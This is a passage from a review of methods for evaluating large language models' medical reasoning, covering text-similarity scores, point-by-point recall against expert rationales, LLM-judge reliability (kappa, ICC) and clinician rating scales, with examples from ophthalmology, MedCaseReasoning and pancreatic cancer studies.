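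Two reviewers compared o1 and GPT-4o on 40 randomly selected questions and noticed a similar problem in some of o1's longer answers. One question asked about the phenol red thread test, which uses a dyed thread to check for dry eye. o1 correctly described the dye, where the thread goes and how its colour changes, but it falsely claimed that the test requires anaesthetic drops, which led it to the wrong option. The reviewers thought it had confused the test with a different one.

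Both studies would be easier to interpret if a second ophthalmologist had explained the same questions without seeing the references, because her scores would show how well a competent explanation does on each measure. Scoring the models' explanations against references for unrelated eye questions would show how much similarity comes from shared vocabulary alone. Srinivasan and colleagues provide neither comparison, so readers cannot tell whether o1's ROUGE-L of 0.12 is near the top or the bottom of the useful range.

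### Traces or justifications?

Srinivasan and colleagues scored the explanations that models gave with their answers. Their prompt asked each model to choose an option and explain the choice, and the outputs they reproduce consist of a letter followed by an explanation. GPT-4o and the other older models had no separate reasoning trace to score. The study set out to assess o1's reasoning, but its similarity scores don't show whether o1's hidden trace contained the same reasons as its explanation.

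In the abstract of the later study, Zou and colleagues do not specify which text they scored for each model, or whether the ophthalmologists read the same text. R1's output could mean its trace, its stated justification or both. OpenAI hides the full traces of o1 and o3-mini, so the text scored for those models must have been shorter than the full trace.

*Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025), which introduced MedR-Bench, describes this problem for three of the same four model families. R1 produced two texts that could count as its reasoning, the marked trace and the reasoning inside its formal answer. o3-mini left out its thinking by default, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Thinking did not separate its reasoning from its answer. These details come from that paper's tests in early 2025, and Zou and colleagues may have set up the models differently. Still,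 collecting whatever each model returned would have produced different kinds of text.

The ophthalmologists' finding follows the same division. They described R1 and Gemini, the two models whose intermediate text a user could see, as detailed. They described o1 and o3-mini as giving summarised justifications, as one would expect if OpenAI's traces were missing from the material. The contrast may therefore reflect what the companies display rather than how thoroughly each model worked through a case. R1 and Gemini may also simply write fuller explanations. A fair comparison would leave out R1's trace and set the same word limit for all four models.

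The similarity scores are loosely consistent with R1 and Gemini having supplied longer texts. Those two models led on BARTScore, where extra relevant text can help, and o3-mini led on ROUGE-L, where brevity can help. In the earlier study, o1 was the verbose model, and it also had a high BARTScore and a low ROUGE-L. METEOR fits this explanation less well, because it usually favours fuller texts, yet o1 came first on it in the later study despite its concise answers. The scores alone can't establish which text they were computed from.

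"Concise" is also a relative description. Srinivasan and colleagues' reviewers found o1's answers structured and detailed, and GPT-4o's summary-like. In another evaluation a few months later, o1 was among the models described as concise. The two evaluations differed in the model versions, the questions and the other models compared. Neither description establishes whether o1 explains enough for a doctor to check a diagnosis.

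### Comparing facts instead of words

Newer models have made accuracy on eye exams less informative. *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering* (Antaki, Mikhail and colleagues, 2025) tested models in August 2025 on 260 questions from the American Academy of Ophthalmology. The questions are behind a paywall, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training than questions from a public set such as MedMCQA. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5 answered 96.5% correctly, compared with 95.8% for o3, 92.7% for o1 and 86.5% for GPT-4o. The difference between GPT-5 and o3 was not statistically significant. *An updated analysis of large language model performance on ophthalmology speciality examinations* (Abbas, Ong and colleagues, January 2026) reports results for a British specialist exam. Some models surpassed the top human scores, according to Eyewire's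 *International study shows large language models now excel on ophthalmology specialty exams*.

Antaki and colleagues also compared explanations, but replaced the text measures with an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge was OpenAI's o4-mini. They asked each model for a one-sentence justification with no step-by-step reasoning, which removed most of the difference in length. For each pair of justifications, the judge had to identify two to four important facts in the Academy's explanation and choose the justification that matched them better. A major contradiction or a wrong disease mechanism disqualified a justification. Under these instructions, if the Academy's explanation says the pressure is raised, the judge should choose "ocular tension is high" over "the pressure is not raised".

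The judge made 1,560 comparisons among four models. Antaki and colleagues converted its choices into strengths with a Bradley–Terry model, in which the ratio of two models' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. GPT-5 had a strength of 0.358, o3 0.323, o1 0.166 and GPT-4o 0.153. The odds of GPT-5 beating o1 were therefore about 2.2 to 1. The confidence intervals for o1 and GPT-4o overlapped, although o1 had answered about 16 more questions correctly.

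That near-tie lends some support to Srinivasan and colleagues' suspicion that o1 explained eye questions no better than GPT-4o. It comes from cleaner references and a method that should detect contradictions, so it deserves more weight than the combined score. But the judge and all four models came from OpenAI, so the comparison could not show whether the judge favored OpenAI's models. The format also excluded the reasoning trace by design. GPT-5's one-sentence justifications matched the experts' facts more often than the other models' did, but the test did not measure whether its longer reasoning did too.

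Another eye study, *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), relies even less on text similarity. Each model has to return a primary diagnosis, four ranked alternatives and five management steps. These are marked against the expected diagnosis and an expert narrative on four diagnostic criteria, then on up to three criteria for harm. A response that recommended pupil-widening drops in angle closure could lose marks for harm even if the rest of its wording closely matched the expert's.

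## Step-by-step comparison with expert rationales

The formulas in the ophthalmology studies mostly compare wording. Several medical benchmarks instead try to automate the way a specialist would compare reasons, by dividing an expert rationale into separate points and checking which of them a model's text contains. These scores are much easier to interpret than ROUGE-L, but they depend on who wrote the points and how carefully the judge checks the text for them.

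### Scoring a trace point by point

An expert, or a language model working from an expert's text, first splits the rationale into scoring points, each of which should contain one reason. A judge then marks each point as present in the trace or absent from it. The judge can be a clinician or an LLM judge. Two fractions summarise the result:

recall = expert points that the trace covers / all expert points

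precision = correct claims in the trace / all claims in the trace

The specialist's rationale in the red-eye case has five points, and the short trace covered three of them. Suppose another model writes a longer trace that makes six claims:

1. A pressure of 54 in one painful red eye means that the pressure has risen suddenly.
2. The haloes and blurred vision suggest a swollen cornea.
3. The pupil is mid-dilated and barely reacts, so the iris is probably blocking the drainage angle.
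4. Uveitis could also cause a painful red eye, but the pupil would usually be small.
5. The left eye's pressure of 15 is normal.
6. Drops that widen the pupil will relieve the blockage.

The first four claims cover the specialist's first four points. The trace omits her fifth, on examining the angle and treating promptly, so recall is 4/5, or 0.8. Five of the six claims are correct, so precision is 5/6, or about 0.83. Both scores are fairly high, even though the trace's only recommendation could make the patient worse.

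Recall also depends on how one divides the rationale into points. The specialist's fifth point combines an examination with a warning about urgency. Counting these separately would make six points and lower recall to 4/6, or 0.67, for the same trace.

Precision is sometimes defined more strictly, as the share of the trace's claims that appear in the reference. Under that definition, precision drops to 4/6 because the remark about the left eye counts against the trace, even though it is true and relevant. Experts rarely list every sound reason, so this definition penalizes a model for giving ones the expert left out. Defining precision by correctness avoids this problem but requires someone to check every claim against the patient's record and medical knowledge. MedThink-Bench and MedCaseReasoning, the two benchmarks with the most detailed published results, therefore score only recall.

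### Five hundred questions with expert-written steps

*Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 multi-step reasoning questions drawn from ten public question sets. The questions cover ten domains, including diagnosis, treatment, pharmacology and ethics. Two physicians independently annotated each question with its reasoning steps, and a third settled disagreements.

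Zhou and colleagues asked twelve models to reason step by step. They then gave an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, the question, the model's rationale and one expert step at a time, and asked whether the rationale supported that step. A rationale's score is the share of expert steps it was judged to support. Medical professionals also scored the rationales by hand. Their scores had correlations of 0.68 to 0.87 with the judge's scores, and −0.17 to 0.45 with text-similarity measures.

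The judge's agreement with the professionals depended mostly on the expert's list. When the judge had to identify the steps a question required without that list, the correlation between its scores and the professionals' fell to between 0.01 and 0.27. It also gave every model an average score of at least 0.82, so it apparently accepted most plausible rationales.

Scoring by hand took an average of 3,708 minutes, or about 62 hours. The LLM judge in this comparison, the 70-billion-parameter medical model HuatuoGPT-o1, took 311 minutes, about a twelfth as long. That figure excludes the time physicians spent writing the reference steps, which they only have to do once.

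A high correlation does not guarantee correct scores, since a judge that scored every rationale 0.2 higher than the professionals did would still correlate perfectly with them. GPT-4o-mini's averages were close to theirs: 0.769 against 0.759 for the best model, and 0.482 against 0.453 for the worst. Other judges were less reliable. Seven larger models gave the same set of rationales averages between 0.52 and 0.55, whereas three small Llama models gave it averages between 0.70 and 0.89. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this sensitivity to the choice of judge a general weakness of clinical benchmarks.

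MedThink-Bench also provides evidence on a point that divides auditors from sceptics, namely whether agreement with experts falls when the answer is wrong. MedGemma-27B, an open medical model from Google, had the highest reasoning score but answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate, at 69.2%, and scored lower on reasoning. Zhou and colleagues do not report recall separately for wrong answers, but their figures set a minimum for it. Even if every correct answer from MedGemma came with perfect recall, its wrong answers must have averaged:

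(0.759 − 0.384) / (1 − 0.384) ≈ 0.61

By the professionals' marking, MedGemma covered at least three fifths of the expert steps on the questions it got wrong, while the weakest model covered less than half across all questions. A doctor who used recall, the share of expert steps covered, to decide whether to trust MedGemma would often have trusted a wrong answer.

This minimum depends on the reported accuracy. Zhou and colleagues extracted the answers with pattern-matching rules, so some of MedGemma's errors may be formatting failures. If its true accuracy were 60%, the minimum would fall to 0.40. The lower score for o3 does not mean that it reasoned less well. OpenAI does not release o3's trace, so the scored text was presumably the explanation o3 wrote for the user, and a short explanation can include fewer of the expert's steps.

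### Reasons taken from case reports

Having experts write rationales is expensive, so other benchmarks take their reference rationales from published case reports, in which doctors describe a patient and discuss how they reached the diagnosis.

MedR-Bench has 1,453 such cases, 957 on diagnosis and 496 on treatment. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, describes how it was built. GPT-4o turned each report into a structured case, and the reference reasoning came from the report's discussion section. All the reports were published after July 2024, which makes it less likely that older models saw them in training, and 656 of the cases involve rare diseases. According to Jiang and colleagues, the models tested on MedR-Bench wrote mostly accurate steps but left out critical ones, as DeepSeek-R1 did in the case of the blocked artery.

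Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCaseReasoning*, used the same kind of source on a larger scale. They started with 98,994 case reports and kept 14,489, of which 897 form the test set. OpenAI's o4-mini rewrote each report as a case presentation, a list of the doctors' reasons and a final diagnosis. Four physicians reviewed 100 of these cases and agreed in 93% that the reasons were faithful to the report and clinically relevant. Zhou and colleagues criticise the dataset for treating reasoning generated by a language model as the truth. That seems too harsh, because o4-mini extracted reasons that clinicians had published, but the remaining 7% still makes small differences between models less meaningful.

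Wu and colleagues score each trace by reasoning recall, the measure that *MedGuideX* later adopted. They average the scores across cases, so a report with two reasons counts as much as one with ten.

In one example, a patient who had received a liver transplant for Wilson disease, which makes copper accumulate in the body, developed psychosis. The doctors diagnosed schizophrenia after ruling out three other causes. Copper had not built up again, the level of tacrolimus (a drug that prevents rejection of the new liver) had not risen before the psychosis began, and the doctors found no sign of drug use or another illness that could explain it. A small Llama model considered only the copper, giving it a recall of 1/3, and wrongly diagnosed psychosis caused by the transplant. After training on other cases from the dataset, it covered all three reasons and answered correctly.

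The trained model's trace also contains an error, despite its perfect recall. As printed, the trace dismisses liver rejection due to missed medication because tacrolimus levels were low. But a doctor would expect low levels if the patient had stopped taking the drug, so they support that explanation. The error did not affect recall because the case report did not list rejection among its reasons.

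DeepSeek-R1 had the highest recall of the untrained models, at 64.2%. Its first diagnosis was right in 32.0% of cases, and at least one of ten attempts was right in 48.0%. When any attempt was correct, Wu and colleagues scored a trace from a correct one, so the 64.2% overrepresents attempts that reached the right diagnosis. They could not score o3 because its full traces were unavailable.

Across the models, recall rose with diagnostic accuracy (a correlation of 0.71), which supports the idea that agreement with experts reflects quality. Recall was slightly more correlated with the length of the trace (0.79). A longer trace has more chances to mention an expert's reason, and recall alone does not penalize the extra text. Fewer than ten models were tested, which is too few to separate the effects of length and ability.

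*MedGuideX* provides a newer comparison on the same benchmark. Its developers converted clinical guidelines into small computer programs, used the programs to generate questions with worked reasoning, and trained a 9-billion-parameter model, MedGuideX-9B, on these questions. The paper reports a reasoning recall of 62.77% for MedGuideX-9B and 50.78% for GPT-5.0. However, GPT-5.0 had higher diagnostic accuracy, at 54.96% compared with 41.36% for MedGuideX-9B.

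Part of the difference in recall may come from the text that the judge read. OpenAI hides GPT-5's full trace, so the judge presumably scored only its visible rationale, and considerations rejected only in the hidden trace could not earn points. MedGuideX-9B was also trained on worked examples that go through a guideline's criteria one by one, a style that suits a checklist.

Physicians also found MedGuideX-9B's rationales more complete. Two physicians compared anonymous responses from both models on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. Each physician judged 20 cases, and the published percentages are consistent with 40 judgements in total. MedGuideX-9B won 36 to 3 on completeness, with one tie, and 17 to 16 on clarity. On faithfulness, which here means sticking to the evidence in the case, it won 17 to 3, with 20 ties. The comparison supports the recall result for correct diagnoses,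 but it did not test whether MedGuideX-9B's more complete rationales would help or mislead a doctor when the diagnosis is wrong.

### How often the judge is right by chance

All these scores depend on a judge's decisions about whether each expert point is present in a trace. The simplest way to test the judge is to have a clinician make the same decisions and count how often they agree. This raw agreement can be high even if the judge has little skill. If a strong model's traces cover 90% of the expert points, a judge that marks every point as present without reading anything will agree with the clinician 90% of the time.

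Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose a clinician and a judge each mark 90% of 200 points as present, and they agree on 85%. By chance, both would say "present" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and "absent" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so p_e is 0.82:

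κ = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

Kappa is so low because both raters mark most points as present, so they would often agree by chance. They agree that 165 points are present and 5 are absent, and they disagree on 30. The judge caught only 5 of the 20 points the clinician found missing, so it is nearly useless for finding what a trace leaves out, despite the 85% agreement. If both raters had marked half the points as present, the same agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

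Wu and colleagues measured their judge's raw agreement with a physician, who reviewed its decisions on 89 pairs of a reason and a trace and found 84 (94.4%) correct. They do not report kappa, but it was probably about 0.89, because the untrained models covered about half of the reasons on average, which presumably puts chance agreement near 0.5. The test would have been more convincing if the physician had assessed the pairs without seeing the judge's decisions.

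Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, audited LLM judges on a much larger scale. They collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models, including several released in early 2026. The judges picked the better of two responses on three sets of general tasks. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, every judge's raw agreement with human experts exceeded its kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa there, but it was only 0.51, even though the model agreed with the experts 84.9% of the time.

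Chance correction alone cannot explain that gap. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, since there are three possible verdicts (the first response, the second, or a tie). Agreement of 85% would then correspond to a kappa of about 0.78, a difference of less than 8 points. A kappa of 0.48, typical of their results, would mean raw agreement of only about 65%. The gap is probably larger because their raw figure leaves out every comparison that the experts called a tie, while kappa includes them. The average gap was 24 points on a second benchmark and 10 on a third. Researchers should therefore not subtract 33 to 41 points from the agreement reported for a medical checklist, where the judge has only two choices and the chance correction depends on the share of checklist points present.

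Other results of the audit carry over more easily. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but was near the bottom on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise an objectively correct answer. A judge that works well on one kind of text therefore needs to be tested again on another. Checking that its verdicts are consistent is not enough, because a consistent judge can still be biased. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdict when it judged the same pair again, but when each pair appeared in both orders, it favoured the response in one position about 69% of the time. This bias could affect designs like Antaki and colleagues' comparison of paired justifications. A judge that marks one point at a time can instead be biased towards marking it "present", as the small Llama models apparently were.

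Some health researchers do report kappa. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested LLM judges on chatbot responses to users with signs of psychosis. Against a human consensus, kappa was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi, but it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 for individual criteria. Agreement could also vary within a medical rationale, where a judge may easily find a repeated test result but misread the reason for excluding a disease, and an overall kappa would not show that difference.

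### Covering a point and getting it right

Even a reliable judge can credit an incorrect statement if the scoring question is not specific enough. For example, if the expert noted a large pupil but the judge is asked only whether the trace mentions the pupil, a trace that describes the pupil as small can still receive credit.

*ExpertLongBench* (2025) separates these two achievements. It has 1,050 examples from 11 professional tasks in nine fields, including medicine, and experts designed a checklist for each task. A language model extracts what the response and the reference each say under every checklist item, and a second step compares them item by item. For the red-eye case, the item "pupil" might contain "mid-dilated, barely reacts" in the reference and "small" in the response, which means the response covers the item but gets it wrong.

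Models did far better on coverage than on accuracy. Jiang and colleagues report that models addressed more than two thirds of the checklist items on average, while the best overall F1 was 33.4 out of 100. Coverage was only weakly related to accuracy. Most of the tasks are not medical, and a model can make more errors in a long professional document than in a paragraph on one diagnosis. Even so, it appears that a high coverage score cannot replace a check of the content.

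The medical benchmarks are stricter than pure coverage, though to different degrees. Zhou and colleagues' judge checks whether the rationale supports an expert's step, which should exclude a trace that states the opposite. Wu and colleagues' judge looks for each reason in the trace, and the physician who verified the judge checked whether the trace had "considered" the step. A trace that rules out uveitis for a false reason might count as having considered the step but not as supporting it.

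Another problem is that all points are weighted equally, so the specialist's fifth point, which includes the warning not to delay treatment, counts no more than the remark about haloes. A trace with an unweighted recall of 0.8 could therefore have omitted either a trivial detail or the emergency. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2026 comparison by Ismail, Chen and Merali in which clinicians weighted each item by its importance. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes items but only 32% to 42% of those critical to safety. The comparison used only five scenarios, all deliberately difficult, so those percentages may not hold for ordinary cases.

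### When several lines of reasoning are sound

A second ophthalmologist might diagnose the red-eye patient correctly without following the first one's list. She could start with the patient's age, since angle closure is more common in older people, and then note that the pain began in the evening, when dim light widens the pupil and can trigger an attack. She might then compare the pressures in the two eyes and conclude that something had suddenly blocked the drainage in one of them. Her reasoning is sound, but it covers only the first of her colleague's five points and part of the third. A model that wrote the same thing would get a recall of 0.2, or 0.4 if the judge counted the partial match.

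Wu and colleagues accept that diagnostic reasoning is subjective. They interpret recall as adherence to patterns seen among many clinicians, and say it does not measure closeness to a single correct standard. This is reasonable for an average over 897 cases by different authors. It is less useful for a single case, because each report gives one team's reasoning, usually written down after the team knew the diagnosis, when hindsight can make a line of argument look more necessary than it was.

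A low score is therefore weak evidence of bad reasoning unless any competent doctor would need the missing points. Wu and colleagues found that models most often missed alternative diagnoses and the findings that exclude them. One patient had adult-onset Still's disease, an inflammatory illness with fever and a rash. A small medical model diagnosed Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection that can look similar. The doctors had ruled out the infection because the rash was salmon-coloured and worsened whenever the fever rose, but the model's trace did not include this argument. This omission explains the error, and a reader with the expert's list could have found it.

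Some matches between a trace and an expert rationale deserve more weight than others. A trace on angle closure will almost certainly mention high pressure and pain, because most textbook descriptions do. Matching the expert on these points shows little more than familiarity with the disease, and Kambhampati and colleagues could fairly attribute it to imitation. Imitation is a weaker explanation when the trace matches a detail of the case, such as the observation that a particular patient's rash followed her fever, at least if the case was not in the training data. Benchmarks could report matches on general and case-specific points separately.

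Researchers could also compare models with physicians by measuring how much of one physician's rationale another's covers. R1's 64.2% on MedCaseReasoning would look like ordinary professional variation if physicians covered 65% of each other's points, but like a serious shortfall if they covered 95%. MedThink-Bench would suit this comparison because two physicians annotated each question independently, provided that researchers kept both versions instead of only the agreed one.

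### Exact checking in school mathematics

Puduppully and colleagues tested traces on artificial school mathematics problems with a program that can determine with certainty whether each step follows from the steps before it. No medical benchmark can do this, and their results suggest what a point-by-point comparison might miss.

The problems describe invented quantities that depend on one another. In one, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). The task is to find the number of organs in each marsh. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so numbers start again from 0 after 22. In the correct trace, each manatee has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16. Multiplying by the number of manatees gives 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14.

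A model could instead add the number of manatees to the number of ilea. The sum would make no sense as a count of organs, but both numbers are the same as before, so it is still 16 and the final answer is still 14. Someone checking the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. Puduppully and colleagues' program rejects the trace because the step uses the wrong quantity. The program also checks that the trace defines every quantity before using it and ends with the quantity in the question.

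The models had 124 million parameters and were trained on problems of up to 15 operations. On the hardest test problems, with 23 operations, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 58.0%, and 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of those traces, or roughly one for every six correct answers, passed every check of format and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities.

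The models trained on traces from other problems answered 82% of questions within the training range correctly but never produced a valid trace. On problems with 15 operations, their accuracy fell to about 20%, compared with 15% for always answering zero.

Medical reasoning does not use arithmetic modulo 23, so coincidences of this exact kind should be rare. But on a multiple-choice exam with four options, an unsound argument that ends in a random choice will be right a quarter of the time. The more important difference between the two fields is that the mathematics checker encodes how the steps depend on one another, whereas the medical reference, a list of scoring points, mostly records which considerations should appear. In the Wilson disease case, the trained model mentioned tacrolimus levels but drew the wrong inference from them about rejection. A checker that encoded how medication,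 drug levels and rejection are related would have caught the error.

The programs behind MedGuideX come closest to such a checker in medicine. Each represents a guideline recommendation as a series of conditions, such as whether a patient is at least 65 or has kidney function below a threshold, and running it shows which conditions led to the recommendation. In principle, a researcher could compare a model's trace with that path exactly. The developers used the paths to write worked examples for the first stage of training. But in the later reinforcement learning, the reward for the final version of MedGuideX depended on the response's format and whether the answer was correct, so a response that reached the right recommendation through the wrong conditions could still receive full reward.

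## Clinicians' ratings of clarity, structure and logic

Clinicians can score a model's writing for qualities such as coherence without anyone having to write an expert rationale. But the scores depend heavily on which text the raters received and what they knew about the case.

### Turning an impression into a number

The main comparisons use Likert scales, on which raters choose a score, usually from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and each score has a description. On a scale for logical coherence, a 3 might mean that the reader has to fill noticeable gaps, a 4 that a few transitions are unclear, and a 5 that there are no gaps. Two careful doctors can easily disagree about whether an unclear transition should lower the score by a point.

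Researchers usually blind the raters by removing the model's name from each text. This stops raters from favouring a company by name, but they may still recognise a model by its writing. Anyone who has used DeepSeek-R1, for example, may recognise its traces by the repeated use of "wait".

For numerical scores, the usual measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts. One common version requires raters to give the same scores, and not merely the same ranking:

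ICC = variance between texts / (variance between texts + variance between raters + remaining variance)

If one rater gives four traces 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter rater gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, they rank the traces identically, but the difference in strictness lowers the ICC to 0.77. If all four traces are good, one rater might give them 4, 5, 4 and 5, and the other 5, 5, 4 and 4. These ratings never differ by more than a point, yet the ICC is 0 because the raters disagree as much about each trace as the traces differ from one another. A low ICC can therefore mean that the raters disagree badly or that the texts are too similar to tell apart, and either way the scores are a poor basis for ranking the texts.

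### Instruments built for doctors' notes

Medical teachers faced this problem long before language models existed. IDEA (interpretive summary, differential diagnosis, explanation of reasoning, and alternatives) is a 15-item form for scoring the notes that medical students write when they admit a patient. Jiang and colleagues cite ICCs of 0.53 for its reporting scores, 0.63 for decision-making and 0.64 for diagnostic reasoning. These values are high enough for giving students feedback but not for deciding whether they pass.

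Revised-IDEA, designed for doctors in specialist training, keeps the four parts and adds descriptions of what earns each score. The interpretive summary is worth up to 4 points and each of the other parts up to 2, for a total of 10. When three physicians scored the same 50 notes, their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.90). All three were on the panel that wrote the descriptions after reviewing 90 notes together, so outside raters might agree less.

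The panel did not have the patients' full records. It scored whether a note showed reasoning but not whether it was accurate, although a supervisor using the form is supposed to judge both. A well-organised note that diagnosed uveitis in the red-eye patient could therefore get high marks even if the diagnosis was wrong.

The alternatives item shows how the form could mislead if applied to a language model. The red-eye model's stated justification would score zero on this item because it never mentions uveitis, while the trace would earn some credit for explaining why uveitis fits less well. Both texts come from the same model and the same case, so the difference reflects only what the reader could see. Doctors also score badly on this item, averaging 0.49 points out of 2 for their notes, so a model that routinely discussed alternatives could outscore them without being better at diagnosis.

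Automating Revised-IDEA scoring has proved difficult even for doctors' notes. *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* merged the explanation and alternatives items because early experiments suggested that the available models would have difficulty distinguishing them. Jiang and colleagues consider the reliability of Revised-IDEA on language models' text still unknown. The two studies that most closely compared R1 with OpenAI's o1 used their own scales.

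### Equal accuracy and unequal marks in pancreatic cancer

In *Punching Above Its Weight*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 questions based on American pancreatic cancer guidelines and asked R1 and o1 to answer them on 13 February 2025, as accurately, briefly and precisely as possible. Two pancreatic surgeons scored the answers. Two other physicians with generative AI expertise scored the reasoning for logical coherence and for error handling, which covers how many errors the reasoning contains and whether the model corrects them.

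| | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers completely correct | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Median comprehensiveness of answers | 5 | 4.5 |
| Median length of answers | 544 characters | 248 characters |
| Median score on each reasoning scale | 5 | 4 |
| Lowest score on each reasoning scale | 4 | 1 |
| Full marks on both reasoning scales | 15 of 20 (75%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |

The clinicians rated R1's reasoning far higher than o1's, although R1 was no more accurate. For R1 they read the trace that DeepSeek displays, but for o1 they read what OpenAI displays in place of the trace, which Li and colleagues describe as a filtered interpretation by a second model. Li and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for o1's lower scores, since the second model may have left out steps that raters found missing from o1's reasoning.

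The character counts cover only the answers. Li and colleagues give no length for the texts that received the reasoning scores, so readers cannot tell how much longer R1's were.

None of the raters knew which model had written which text, although the format may have given it away. The two who scored the reasoning saw neither the questions nor the answers, so a correct answer couldn't improve their opinion of the reasoning behind it. But this also made errors harder to spot, since they couldn't tell whether the trace addressed all of the question. The two agreed with each other less than the surgeons did (kappa 0.62 compared with 0.81).

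The published ranges point to a more serious problem, which Li and colleagues do not discuss. The raters approved of R1's reasoning behind two answers that the surgeons considered mostly or completely wrong. The surgeons gave those answers no more than 2 points for accuracy, but R1's lowest score on either reasoning scale was 4. On the error scale, a 4 means that any errors are minor and do not significantly undermine the explanation.

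One of those questions was about adagrasib, a drug for tumours with a particular mutation. Both models answered that it was not indicated in pancreatic cancer, but the guidelines had recommended it as a later treatment since March 2023. A reader who doesn't know the guidelines may find nothing wrong with an orderly argument for the outdated answer.

### A comparison without traces in neuroradiology

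*Open-source versus proprietary large language models for academic writing in medicine* (Eminovic, Levita and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two models on finished texts only. Each model wrote five essays and five short answers on neuroradiology, the imaging of the brain and nervous system. The paper appeared in September 2026, but the texts date from 18 February 2025, five days after those in the pancreatic study, so it doesn't cover newer models.

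Two radiologists scored the anonymised texts, in random order, on 14 five-point criteria. R1 averaged 3.23 and o1 3.02. R1 scored higher on reasoning depth, coherence, subtlety and use of evidence, with uncorrected p-values between 0.015 and 0.043, but no criterion remained significant after a Holm correction. The correction accounts for the greater chance of finding a difference by luck when testing many criteria. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, which gives 14 × 0.015 = 0.21, above the usual limit of 0.05.

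The radiologists' ICC was 0.466, which Eminovic and colleagues call poor. They rightly describe the study as exploratory, since it had only ten tasks and the two raters had devised the criteria themselves.

The radiologists agreed more on seven yes-or-no items, such as whether a text kept to its word limit, with a kappa of 0.746. The two statistics are not directly comparable, and some of the yes-or-no items were more objective. Still, the pattern fits a finding Jiang and colleagues cite from research on LLM judges, in which replacing subjective Likert items with yes-or-no questions raised the average agreement of twelve judges by 0.45, without correcting for chance.

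Raters can prefer texts for how they integrate evidence even when more than a third of the references are fabricated. R1 scored higher than o1 on this measure, but when Eminovic and colleagues looked up each reference, they confirmed that 18 of R1's 49 were fabricated, compared with one of o1's 39. However, they could not find another 25 of o1's, and R1 cited more real publications (27 against 13), so the raters' preference had some basis.

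### Reading traces for errors

Experts can look for the place where the reasoning goes wrong instead of giving an overall mark. When Moëll and colleagues did this for R1's seven wrong answers, in four of them R1 had identified the patient's condition in its trace but then chosen the wrong next step, so a doctor who checked only the diagnosis would have missed the error. One of the four was the blocked artery. In another, R1 identified a skin disease called porphyria cutanea tarda but chose a drug over the first-line treatment, removing blood, because the patient's iron level was normal. In the third, it identified a persistent opening between two large vessels in a premature baby's chest but chose surgery before trying medication. In the fourth, it identified niacin, a cholesterol drug, as the cause of a woman's flushing but replaced the drug instead of treating the flushing.

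The niacin case also shows how much an error analysis depends on who reads the trace. In the medical review, the clinician credits the trace with recognising the side effect and ruling out rare tumours. Later, in their classification of errors, Moëll and colleagues fault the same trace for attributing the flushing to rare tumours. The two descriptions cannot both be right. They relied on one clinician for the medical review and report no measure of agreement.

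Xu and colleagues had two ophthalmologists classify errors independently, using categories fixed after a pilot on 60 questions. The fixed categories helped the ophthalmologists reach high agreement (kappa 0.885), but they were explaining answers already marked wrong, which is easier than noticing an error in a trace whose answer might be right. On diagnostic questions, R1, Gemini 2.0 Pro, o1 and o3-mini most often erred by ignoring an important sign or part of the patient's history. On management questions, the models most often misinterpreted medical information or recommended something other than the first-line option.

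Some of the errors were also debatable. One question was about how to tell an inflammatory mass in the tear gland from acute inflammation of the gland. R1 matched the answer key by choosing a blood test and ultrasound, while Gemini and o1 chose an MRI scan. Xu and colleagues accept that MRI can also distinguish the two conditions, but say it is not the first choice because it costs more.

Faulty exam questions can also make good reasoning look bad. In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) examined the 63 questions that o1 got wrong out of 1,273 in MedQA, the collection that Moëll and colleagues had sampled. They checked each question against its original source. Fourteen had lost a figure needed for the answer, and twelve had ambiguities that the source had since corrected, which left 37 clear failures. Faulty questions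 might also explain some of R1's seven errors.

Neither o1 nor o3-mini pointed out a missing figure or an ambiguity in any of the 26 faulty questions. A December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 did so for six. One question required the model to interpret a missing graph of pressure and volume in a patient's heart. A rater who read only the trace could give high marks to a coherent argument about a graph the model had never received.

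Liu and colleagues sorted the 37 failures into four groups and then tested three other models on the same questions:

| Type of error | o1 | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudging which findings matter | 11 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Treatment decisions | 11 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 9 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Ethics and statistics | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Total wrong, out of 37 | 37 | 22 | 19 | 23 |

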